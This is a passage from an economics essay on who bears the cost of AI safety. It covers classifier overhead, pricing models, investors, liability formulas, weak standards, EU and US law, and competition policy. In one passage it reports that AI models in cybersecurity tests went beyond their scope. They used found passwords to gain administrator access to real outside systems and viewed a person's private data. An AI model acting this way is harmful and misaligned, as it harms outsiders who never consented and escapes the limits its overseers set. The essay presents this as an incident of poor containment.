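A limit on pace would also have to cover work that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh find that an agreement to limit pace is harder to sustain when a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Extending the delay between building and releasing a model from one month to six protects the public from its misuse for five more months, but a rival that relies on public releases also learns of a broken agreement five months later.

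## Who pays for safety

A provider that tests a model for another month has to pay the testers, find computing power for them and wait a month longer for the new model's revenue. Some safety costs, like the testers' pay, are the same however many people use the service. Others grow with each question users ask, and some are lost revenue, which never appears in the accounts. Who pays depends largely on the kind of cost.

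### What the work costs

Research, evaluation and safety training are fixed costs. A developer pays them once for each model, so the cost per user depends mainly on the number of users. Spending $1 billion a year would come to 83 cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but $100 each for a service with ten million. No large AI company is known to publish its annual spending on this work. Counting safety staff would give only a rough estimate, because an engineer who teaches a model to follow instructions improves both its safety and its usefulness.

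Costs per query are better documented, at least for filters. Anthropic protects some models with classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and stop it if it looks dangerous. They are mainly meant to block universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

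*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that needs less computing, in which a very simple detector checks every exchange and a second, more capable classifier backs it up. It refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic. The paper reports an overhead of 3.5 percent, but this is relative to the previous generation of classifiers, so it is not directly comparable with 23.7 percent. If this means the new system needs 3.5 percent of the computing the old one did, and the old one added 23.7 percent, the new one adds less than 1 percent.

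On that reading, filtering has become cheap enough that cost is a poor excuse for leaving free users without it. But other protections, such as having people review flagged conversations or sending sensitive topics to a stronger model, also cost money per query, and no public figures exist for them. If the stronger model cost ten times as much per answer and handled 2 percent of questions, the average cost of an answer would rise by 18 percent.

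The true cost of computing also depends on how busy the machines are. When they are full, every safety check displaces a query that somebody would have paid for, but when they are idle, the same check costs little more than electricity. Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO) in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company admitted it had underestimated its computing needs in the past and warned that overestimating them could leave it with expensive idle equipment.

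Forgone revenue from delays, refusals and shorter sessions is the hardest cost to measure. If refusals were random, someone who asks ten questions a day would be refused about once every 200 days at a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. But they aren't random, and a biologist would be refused far more often than a cook. No provider has published how many customers it loses to refusals or what a month's delay costs it.

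Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data retention on the Fable model among the reasons. If this means the 30-day storage of requests introduced in June, a safety measure that mostly protects outsiders visibly hurt sales. But the same list includes several unpopular versions of another Claude model, a strong new rival from OpenAI and a seasonal dip, so nobody can say how much of the slowdown retention caused.

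### Passing on a cost when the price is zero

Suppose a new check costs each firm in the two-firm model d dollars a year per user. If prices can move, competition keeps net revenue per user, m, equal to stickiness, t, whatever it costs to serve a user. Both firms raise their prices by d, nobody switches, and users pay the whole cost, so pass-through, the share of a cost increase that a firm shifts to its customers, is 100 percent. If only one firm has to make the check, it raises its price by only two thirds of d, because beyond that the loss of users outweighs the gain. Its rival then raises its own price by a third of d, so the rival's users pay more too.

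Pass-through works differently when the price is stuck at zero. With m at $20 and t at $10, each firm would like to pay users $10 a year and can't. A check that costs $4 makes it want to pay them $6 instead, which it also can't do, so the price stays at zero and the firm pays for the check. Net revenue falls from m to m − d. The gain from one more unit of safety was mf/(2t), where f is the visible share, so this incentive falls by

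fd/(2t)

and firms supply less of any quality that users can see. If d is large enough to push m below t, charging a fee becomes profitable, and users pay whatever part of d exceeds the original gap between m and t.

The table shows the results for a visible share of 0.5 and a g of 0.1, where g measures how steeply the cost of safety rises. All amounts are in dollars per user per year.

| Cost of the check, d | Fee | Net revenue, m | Visible safety supplied |
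|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 14 | 4 | 10 | 2.50 |

In the second row, users pay nothing but lose a dollar's worth of visible safety. The firm saves 90 cents per user by supplying less of it, so its owners bear $3.10 of the $4 cost. The check may be well worth the loss to users if it protects outsiders from something serious, but a government that requires it should not expect the firm to leave the rest of the product unchanged.

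For protections that put users off, the effect is reversed, and the firm has less reason to drop a strict refusal policy.

Fixed costs do not affect m, so they change neither the price nor the incentive to compete. The owners pay them in full, unless the costs are so high that one of the firms closes. Fixed costs are therefore the hardest to pass on in the short run, and a firm trying to save its owners money may cut them first.

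No real company would set up card payments to collect $4 a year. It would look for some other way to recover the money.

### A slightly worse free service

A provider can pay for safety on its free plan by showing more advertising, though this also changes every other plan it offers. It can also limit how many messages free users send, which lowers every cost that grows with the number of queries. OpenAI treated the two as substitutes when it let free users turn off advertisements in exchange for a lower message limit.

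A usage limit affects the heaviest users. Many are students or programmers who lose something useful, but some depend on the assistant more than is good for them, and the limit may itself protect them. It is a crude protection, because it might also end a conversation in the middle of a crisis.

The provider can also give free users a smaller model. Suppose serving a free user costs $5 a year, an invented figure. A filter that adds 23.7 percent to that would cost about $1.19, which is more than ChatGPT earns from advertising per weekly user. A smaller model that costs a quarter less to run would save $1.25, enough to pay for the filter. The filter would protect the user against some harms, but the smaller model would give worse answers about everything else, including medicine.

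There is little direct evidence on whether free users get less safety. Training defaults and server security are mostly the same on free and personal paid plans. Free and paying customers both use Claude.ai, but the 2025 classifier paper gives only one figure for the rise in refusals across its sample from the site. Advertising is one clear difference between plans. A weaker model is not necessarily less careful, since flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent in recommending help to a suicidal user.

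Incentives also differ by type of protection. Dall'Ara and Sartori's seller deliberately makes worse versions of its product so that keen buyers will pay for the full one. A provider could do this with accuracy, which people notice. It would weaken invisible protections on the free plan only to save money, because no one would upgrade to escape a danger they can't see. For outside safety, there is even a case for treating free accounts more strictly, because a fraudster can open hundreds of them without giving a card number.

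A fair test would put the same requests to free and paid accounts of one service, on the same days, and record which model answered. If one plan gave safe answers 90 percent of the time and the other 95 percent, researchers would need about 430 conversations on each plan to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, although it would cost less than many of the experiments on flattery.

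### Letting subscribers pay

About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for a subscription. If safety cost $1 per user per year and subscribers covered all of it, each would pay $12 a year, or $1 a month. That is 5 percent of the monthly price of Plus and 12.5 percent of the monthly price of Go.

Competition limits how long subscribers will keep paying to protect free users. A rival with fewer free users per subscriber, such as Claude, needs a smaller surcharge and can use the difference to cut its price or improve its model. The burden of protecting free users is therefore heaviest for companies with the most free users relative to their revenue from paying customers.

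Google can avoid the problem because its advertising business can subsidize Gemini. Spending an extra dollar a year on each of Gemini's 60 million daily phone users in December 2025 would have cost Google about 0.025% of its advertising revenue. Cohen and colleagues argue that companies without such a business cannot match this subsidy indefinitely. They also found that the market grew after each of the 15 product launches they studied, so companies have not yet had to compete for a fixed number of users. If growth slows, companies that depend on subscriptions will find it harder to bear costs that are small for Google.

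### Companies that build on somebody else's model

Business customers pay for a good deal of safety because an accident would cost them money. Many build an AI developer's model into their own products, so both they and the developer can work on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much each will invest in it.

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that use the same supplier's model to answer customers. The chatbot might give somebody bad legal advice about canceling a booking, and the agency would suffer for it. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, each agency decides how much training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

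a + b/(x + y^ρ)^β

Here x is the amount of safety data the agency collects for training, and y is the amount the supplier collects. ρ is between 0 and 1 because the supplier's data suits each agency's work less well. a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β measures how quickly training prevents them.

Competing agencies invest heavily because an agency that lowers its costs wins customers from the others. Suppose five agencies offer services that are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and β is 1. By Tsoy's formulas, a cut in one agency's costs is worth 3.7 times as much to that agency as to the supplier and agencies together, because most of its gain is a loss to its rivals. The agencies then bring the total safety training behind each chatbot to 1.9 times the level that would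 maximize the industry's profit. The same effect can make firms in the two-firm model supply too much visible safety.

The agencies may still invest too little, even though they invest more than the industry would like. Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that would be best for the industry and its customers combined, and in this example the agencies exceed it by about 9 percent. But that calculation leaves out the uncompensated harm customers suffer in accidents. If this harm is more than about 22 percent of what accidents cost the agencies, and training can prevent all of it, the agencies invest too little.

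Adding competitors does not necessarily help either. With two agencies instead of five, each would have more profit to protect, and the total training behind each chatbot would be about a quarter higher. Competition makes each agency do more safety work than would be best for the industry, but it also shrinks the business that this work protects.

In this analysis, the supplier suffers no direct loss from accidents and gains from safety only because it can charge a higher fee for a safer model. But it has already paid for the training by the time it negotiates the fee, and each agency gives up only part of the benefit. The agencies would all be better off if they paid more for extra training, but they don't do so when they negotiate separately.

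A flat subscription, charged on top of the cost of computing, doesn't affect how much an agency sells. A fee per token (a small piece of text) makes each sale more expensive, so the agency loses customers to its rivals. In the example with five agencies, each dollar the supplier receives through a per-token fee costs an agency about $1.41, so the agency bargains harder to avoid it. Suppose the supplier can claim half of what they bargain over, ρ is 0.5, and the agencies add some training of their own in any case. The supplier then collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry under a flat fee, and an eighth under a per-token fee.

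While the agencies still do their own training, a supplier that does too little mostly causes duplicated work. Each agency makes up the difference, so the chatbots end up just as safe, but five companies separately teach the same model not to give legal advice. If the agencies have stopped adding any training, a supplier that does too little leaves every product less safe.

If the supplier is made responsible for part of the agencies' existing accident costs, it raises its fee by enough to cover them, and everyone's investment and profit stay the same. This is full pass-through again, and it requires a fee that the supplier can raise.

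Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and deals with ordinary errors that become rarer as training data grows. The analysis also leaves out free consumer services, since all its firms charge for what they sell. OpenAI, for example, both supplies the model for ChatGPT and runs the service, and its free users never negotiate a higher fee for a safer version. They may still benefit when other customers negotiate. If a bank pays for a model that makes fewer mistakes, the developer often adds the same improvements to the model everybody uses. Free users gain accuracy and resistance to data leaks quite well this way, but safety for people outside the transaction improves much less.

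### What investors are being asked to fund

Anthropic's IPO filing shows how much room investors have given one company to spend on safety. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its reported loss of about $80 billion came not from spending but from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, after those shares rose in value.

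On these figures, Anthropic could afford much more safety research if its owners wanted it, but its margins are thinner than one would expect from its cash. In the third quarter, it made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion on revenue of $16.8 billion, a margin of 11 percent. Increasing its costs by 1 percent would have reduced that profit by 8 percent.

The company has also promised to spend far more on computing than it has. Mills puts these commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut back fairly quickly. If sales fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay its computing suppliers, and safety research is one of the few large expenses it could reduce at will.

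Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom to resist shareholders who want it to spend less on safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. A company formed by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders who think Anthropic spends too much on safety therefore can't vote the directors out, but they can sell their shares, which still matters to a company that may need to raise more money.

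These arrangements allow directors to spend money on outsiders, but they don't set an amount. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) point out that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when that benefit "becomes costly", and wonders whether competition from permissive Chinese models will lead American companies to loosen their restrictions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Anthropic may be doing this only to attract investors, since a promise to give up profits could put them off. But investors who buy shares on that understanding will have some reason to complain if the company later accepts those costs.

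The filing covers the whole company, and most of its customers pay, so it is a poor guide to the economics of free assistants. OpenAI's accounts would be more useful, because it has by far the most free users. It is also a public benefit corporation that has applied to sell shares, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that it did so confidentially. Outsiders can therefore still only guess how much OpenAI loses on a typical free user and how much of that loss is due to safety.

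### The people who pay when nobody else does

If a provider leaves out a worthwhile protection, the people harmed bear the losses, such as stolen savings or a broken computer system. They usually don't know that a company saved money by leaving them unprotected.

In an example Anthropic disclosed, Mills reports, four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and looked at a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The tests were the kind of safety work that protects outsiders, but Anthropic contained them poorly and so shifted part of the burden onto outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

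Anthropic's filing has over 90 pages of such risks, up to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also concedes that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Mills and Chakravorti are describing the same pages, which were written for investors. Securities law requires a company to warn people who might lose money on its shares, so the filing presents a catastrophe as a risk to the business. In a prospectus for the public, the company would have to estimate who else might be hurt, how badly, and what it was spending to prevent it.

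Suppose a provider can save $1 million by skipping a test that has a 1 percent chance of preventing $500 million of damage to other people. Skipping it costs those people $5 million on average. If the courts would make the provider pay for a tenth of the damage, its expected liability is $500,000, so it still saves money by skipping the test.

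## How regulation changes safety spending

If courts made that provider pay for all the damage instead of a tenth, its expected liability would rise to $5 million, and it would save money by running the $1 million test. Governments can also set minimum standards, make firms disclose what they do, help users switch, or limit advertising and the use of data. Each instrument changes a different part of the two-firm model's ratio of actual safety to the best level, mf/[t(1 + e)].

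### What each instrument changes

With m at $20 and t at $10, firms supply 30 percent of the best level of the protection discussed earlier, which has a visible share of 0.3 and benefits outsiders as much as users. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time, by invented amounts.

| Instrument | What changes | New ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Nothing | 0.30 |
| Minimum standard | Firms must supply 60 percent of the best level | 0.60 |
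| Disclosure | f rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Easier switching | t falls from $10 to $8 | 0.38 |
| Limits on advertising or data | m falls from $20 to $15 | 0.23 |
| Liability | Firms pay for half the harm to outsiders | 0.55 |
| Subsidy | The government pays half the cost of safety work | 0.60 |

Liability adds a term to the formula. If a firm must pay for a share z of the harm to outsiders, the ratio becomes

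(mf/t + ze)/(1 + e)

This leaves out the compensation the firm still pays for accidents it fails to prevent, which lowers m. If that compensation were $2 a year per user, the ratio in the table would be 0.52 instead of 0.55.

The right policy depends on the type of protection. Disclosure does little to increase spending on tests that benefit only outsiders, because users gain nothing from them. Halving the cost of these tests doesn't help either if they bring in no revenue. The remaining options are standards, liability and public funding of the full cost. When f is negative, as it may be for strict refusals, easier switching reduces safety and a lower m increases it.

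A standard also doesn't have to be exact to improve on the market. With g at 0.1, firms in this example supply $3 of safety per user, and the best level is $10. Any standard between $3 and $17 would produce a larger net benefit than the market does if the firms stayed open, but above about $14 they would spend more than they earn and close. A regulator who is unsure of the best level should therefore worry more about closures than about slightly exceeding it.

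### When a rule weakens safety it does not cover

If a privacy rule stops firms from using conversations to choose advertisements, and m falls from $20 to $15, privacy improves but each new user is worth a quarter less to firms. They therefore supply a quarter less of every other protection that users can see and want, such as accuracy in medical answers.

As with a costly safety check, the loss occurs only because the price is stuck at zero. A rule that adds only a fixed cost, such as an annual audit, doesn't have this effect.

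Advertising limits are more complicated because they can also remove a reason to neglect safety. The earlier protection that helps only users had a ratio of 0.2. It shortens their use of the service, so the firm loses 40 cents of advertising revenue for every dollar the protection is worth to a user. A ban on advertising removes that loss, and the ratio rises as long as m stays above about $6.67. If the ban halves m to $10, the ratio is 0.3. The firm would then be more willing to tell a lonely user to call a friend, but less willing to pay for accurate medical answers.

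A government that limits advertising or data could therefore add a standard for the visible protections it expects firms to cut.

### Can a weak standard reduce safety?

Economists disagree about whether a minimum standard can lower safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The regulator announces a standard, and the two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer then does its safety work, and the specialist adds more. Revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product, and each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

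Their example has revenue of 1 per unit of safety and the same costs for both firms. If the firms split the revenue evenly, the model gives these results:

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
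| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no standard, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. Under a standard of 0.49, the specialist has to reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing, so the developer stops its safety work. The specialist still makes just enough profit to stay in business. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety.

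Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. They also find that standards for both firms can raise safety and profits together, as in the last row. Each firm would like the other to do more but can't trust it to, and the law requires both to do so. This gives AI companies a commercial reason to ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no such effect in the model of travel agencies that use the same supplier's AI. A standard for the agencies' chatbots changes nothing if the chatbots would have met it anyway, and a stricter one never reduces total safety training. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues assuming quadratic costs and not modeling competition and bargaining directly.

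Quadratic costs are probably not the reason, since Laufer and colleagues expect almost the same proof to work for costs that rise with higher powers. The firms in their paper also bargain, but before the developer has done any safety work, so a developer that then does none keeps its full share of the revenue. The supplier in Tsoy's paper negotiates its fee after training the model. If it has skimped, each agency has more work left to pay for and will agree only to a lower fee.

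Changing only the timing of the negotiation removes the effect from Laufer and colleagues' example. Suppose the two firms negotiate a lump-sum fee after the developer has finished, and split the remaining profit evenly. With no standard, the developer adds 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75. A standard below that total then changes nothing, because if the developer did less, the standard could only reduce the profit the firms share.

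The downstream firms also behave differently. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount to what it receives, while Tsoy's agencies make up any shortfall from their own target. A standard below that target requires nothing new of them, so the supplier has no new reason to do less.

Tsoy's timing seems closer to how most companies buy AI, since a developer usually trains a model before setting its price. Laufer and colleagues' timing better describes a long contract that promises the developer a fixed share of revenue. Neither danger applies to a company that runs a free assistant on its own model, because it has no specialist to leave the work to. A law that covers only the operators of companion apps could create the problem if those operators rent their models on long contracts with a fixed revenue share.

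A weak standard is also harmless for protections that bring in no revenue, because the developer was not supplying them before. Many protections for outsiders bring in no revenue.

### Standards and new companies

Regulators often demand more of large companies than of small ones, which makes it easier for new companies to enter. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) calculate how much easier in *Safety vs. Performance*. In their analysis, an established company and a newcomer each train a model on examples, some labeled with the most useful answer and others with the safest. The established company faces a stricter safety requirement, from regulators or the public, so it must use more of the safe examples, which makes its model less useful. The newcomer can enter if its model performs at least as well.

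If the newcomer's safety requirement is weaker than the established company's, it can enter with a finite amount of data even if the established company has an infinite amount. The paper also gives results for a rate of improvement that other researchers measured in language models. When the established company has little data, a newcomer with no safety requirement needs about as much. In a middle range, if the established company's data grows 16-fold, the amount the newcomer needs grows only about eightfold. Beyond that range, the amount it needs stops growing.

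Making the two requirements more alike quickly removes the newcomer's advantage. When the gap between the performance the two companies could reach with unlimited data is halved, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data, or about 15 times as much once the gap is small.

The newcomer enters the market by being less safe, which Jagadeesan and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Their result depends on users choosing the best-performing model and on safety making a model less useful. Where safety and usefulness go together, as with accurate answers, a weaker requirement gives a newcomer less of an advantage. This suggests exempting small companies from paperwork before exempting them from rules that protect third parties, since a fraud victim loses the same amount whether the fraudster used a small company's model or a large one's.

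### How much should a firm pay for harm?

Making firms pay for all the harm they cause sounds like the obvious rule, but it can stop them from releasing useful systems. Choi and colleagues derive a different level for a firm with no rivals. A safe system earns the firm 1 and gives consumers a further benefit of C. A dangerous one costs society D, of which the firm pays L. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, the firm gains from a release when

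1 − p > pL

and society gains when

(1 − p)(1 + C) > pD

Dividing the second condition by 1 + C makes it identical to the first if

L = D/(1 + C)

The same level also aligns the firm's choice with society's when the firm can test the system privately before deciding.

Suppose D is 20 and C is 1, as in the earlier release example. The formula sets L at 10, and both the firm and society favor release when p is below 9.1 percent. If the firm had to pay the full 20, it would release only when p was below 4.8 percent. At 7 percent, a release is worth 0.46 to society on average, but a firm under full liability would lose 0.47 on average and hold the system back, because it would bear all of the harm and receive only half of the benefit.

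Free services make this problem worse, because users may gain far more than the provider earns. If C were 9, the firm would pay for only a tenth of the harm under the formula. A government might find it hard to justify compensating victims for only a tenth of their losses because other people benefit so much from the service.

The formula also has a drawback when firms can make a system safer, a possibility the model leaves out. Cutting p by one percentage point saves society 1 percent of 1 + C + D, or 0.22 in this example. It saves the firm 1 percent of 1 + L, or 0.11, so the firm will pay at most half of what the improvement is worth to society. L would have to be 21 to correct this, which is more than the full harm. A single level of liability therefore can't produce both the right release decisions and the right amount of care. A government could use liability for one and a minimum standard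 for the other.

Liability set by the formula doesn't always stop a race to release either. In the earlier two-firm game, with a correlation of 0.5 and perfect testing, raising L from 5 to 10 stops the race when p is 20 percent. But if p is between 9.1 and about 11.4 percent, each firm is still better off releasing early, whatever its rival does, because the lead is worth more than the expected loss. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for example through public support for open-weight models, and making AI systems less alike by giving academic researchers more computing power and data. They favor direct rules based on each system's risk where governments can't do enough of this.

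Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, cited by Choi and colleagues, find that a tax on expected harm falls short because a regulator can't observe what developers believe about the risk. They propose separate policies for experiments and public release.

### Firms too small to pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose the provider that could skip the $1 million test is a startup with $5 million in assets. Even if a law made it liable for all the damage, it would go bankrupt after paying $5 million. With a 1 percent chance of damage, its expected payment is at most $50,000, so it skips the test.

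Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged careful firms less. The startup would then pay for its risk every year, before any accident. But insurers have few past AI disasters to base a price on, and a premium close to the expected damage of $5 million would use up all the startup's money. That would be the right result if its product were worth less than the damage, but a loss if users gained much more from it than the startup could charge.

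Minimum standards don't depend on a firm's ability to pay after an accident, but they often impose a fixed cost. A compliance program costing $10 million a year comes to less than a cent for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A service with 500,000 users and annual net revenue of $20 per user would spend all of that revenue on the same program.

Tsoy finds that overly strict standards can lead companies to stop using AI, or drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies for safety work avoid both outcomes and raise safety and profits, though taxpayers fund them. A tax on the industry could recover part of the money, since the companies as a group would gain if their supplier did more safety training.

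### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cover free software because they apply to any commercial supply, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Under the directive's introductory notes, software counts as a product even when people use it over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, so it should cover new models released after that date. Courts may have to decide how it applies to an assistant already on the market that its provider keeps updating.

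A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. Terms of service can't exclude this liability, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. But a company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

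The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. A provider could therefore have to pay compensation if its agent deletes a user's only copies of family photographs. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so it doesn't help the pensioner who loses savings to a fake bank letter, although the pensioner may have a claim under other laws. A patient injured when criminals use AI to attack a hospital has a better chance, because a third party's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the patient would still have to show that the model was defective. It is also uncertain whether the directive covers harm from bad advice, because it doesn't treat information as a product.

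If the company is insolvent, a member state may compensate victims through a special fund, preferably not with public money. This helps the victims, but it won't make small firms more careful unless riskier firms pay more into the fund.

The EU had also planned a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the parliament is divided. One Green member compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, and said "we never call" such a charger innovative.

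The EU's AI Act mainly regulates what companies do before an accident. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and, like the liability rules, apply whether or not users pay. Developers must document their models. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine for these developers is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the limit would be $1.2 billion.

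Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which directly addresses spending. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each serious risk, and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code requires "appropriate" resources without specifying an amount, so a regulator would have to judge whether a safety team of 20 is too small.

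In the United States, states have written most of the binding rules. California passed two laws in 2025. Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as OpenAI earns in 13 minutes at its July 2026 rate.

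The White House accord of September 2026 adds voluntary commitments on safety teams and auditors. The table compares what firms would pay for under these rules.

| Rule | Main spending | Free services |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Compensation, and the testing, records and insurance that reduce it | Included if the supply is commercial |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, and for the most capable models testing, security and incident reports | Included |
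| California SB 243 | Crisis procedures, reminders and annual reports | Included |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Included, because the law applies to the developer |
| White House accord | Safety teams and auditors | Included, because the commitments apply to the company |

None of these rules sets a minimum budget. Most of the spending is a fixed cost, so it should not weaken competition on visible safety. SB 243 is the main exception, because answering people in crisis costs more as the number of users grows.

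Lawsuits can change safety spending faster than legislation does. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion service, over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. A week later, OpenAI announced parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. The company may already have been working on them, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up the work.

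### What earlier digital rules cost

The best evidence on how digital rules affect spending comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The law restricted how firms could use personal data, much like the data limits that lower m in the model.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, European firms reduced the data they stored by 26 percent and their computing by 15 percent relative to the American firms. The paper estimates that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data.

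After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, large suppliers of website technology gained ground on small ones, at least at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as showing advertisements or measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They tended to drop the small ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall drop in supplier use and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

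The GDPR had a larger effect on free apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law led about a third of existing apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. The paper estimates that the law will eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third. That estimate excludes any benefit from better privacy, so it can't show whether the law did more good than harm.

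The two-firm model predicts that firms would neglect other kinds of safety after the GDPR reduced what they could earn from data, but none of these studies measured whether they did. Researchers could test this by checking whether European apps fixed security faults more slowly after May 2018 than similar apps elsewhere.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's cost. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a quality management system from nothing at €193,000 to €330,000, which a large company could spread over many products but a startup could not.

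These figures are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model, where the largest expenses are expert time, computing power and delay. Regulators could see whether a rule had increased safety work or only paperwork if they asked companies to report all three for each major release.

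## Competition law when quality is the only term of trade

Most safety rules apply to a provider regardless of how many rivals it has, while competition law (antitrust law in the United States) governs how rivals compete. It can stop companies from merging, shutting out competitors or making agreements with them when customers would get a worse deal. Authorities usually identify a worse deal by a higher price, so a free assistant that becomes less safe is a difficult case for them.

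### Five percent of nothing

Before an authority can call a company dominant, it has to decide which products compete with the company's own. The standard method is to imagine one firm that owns every product in a group, and ask whether that firm would profit from a lasting price rise of about 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to something outside the group, the authority adds that product and asks again.

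The test of a 5 percent price rise doesn't work for a free product, because 5 percent of zero is zero. The alternative is to imagine a small but significant and lasting fall in quality. China's Supreme People's Court suggested this in 2014, in a dispute between the software companies Qihoo 360 and Tencent, though only as a guide to rough judgment. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took up much the same idea, asking whether a firm that controlled Facebook and Instagram would gain by making them about 5 percent worse than they would be under competition.

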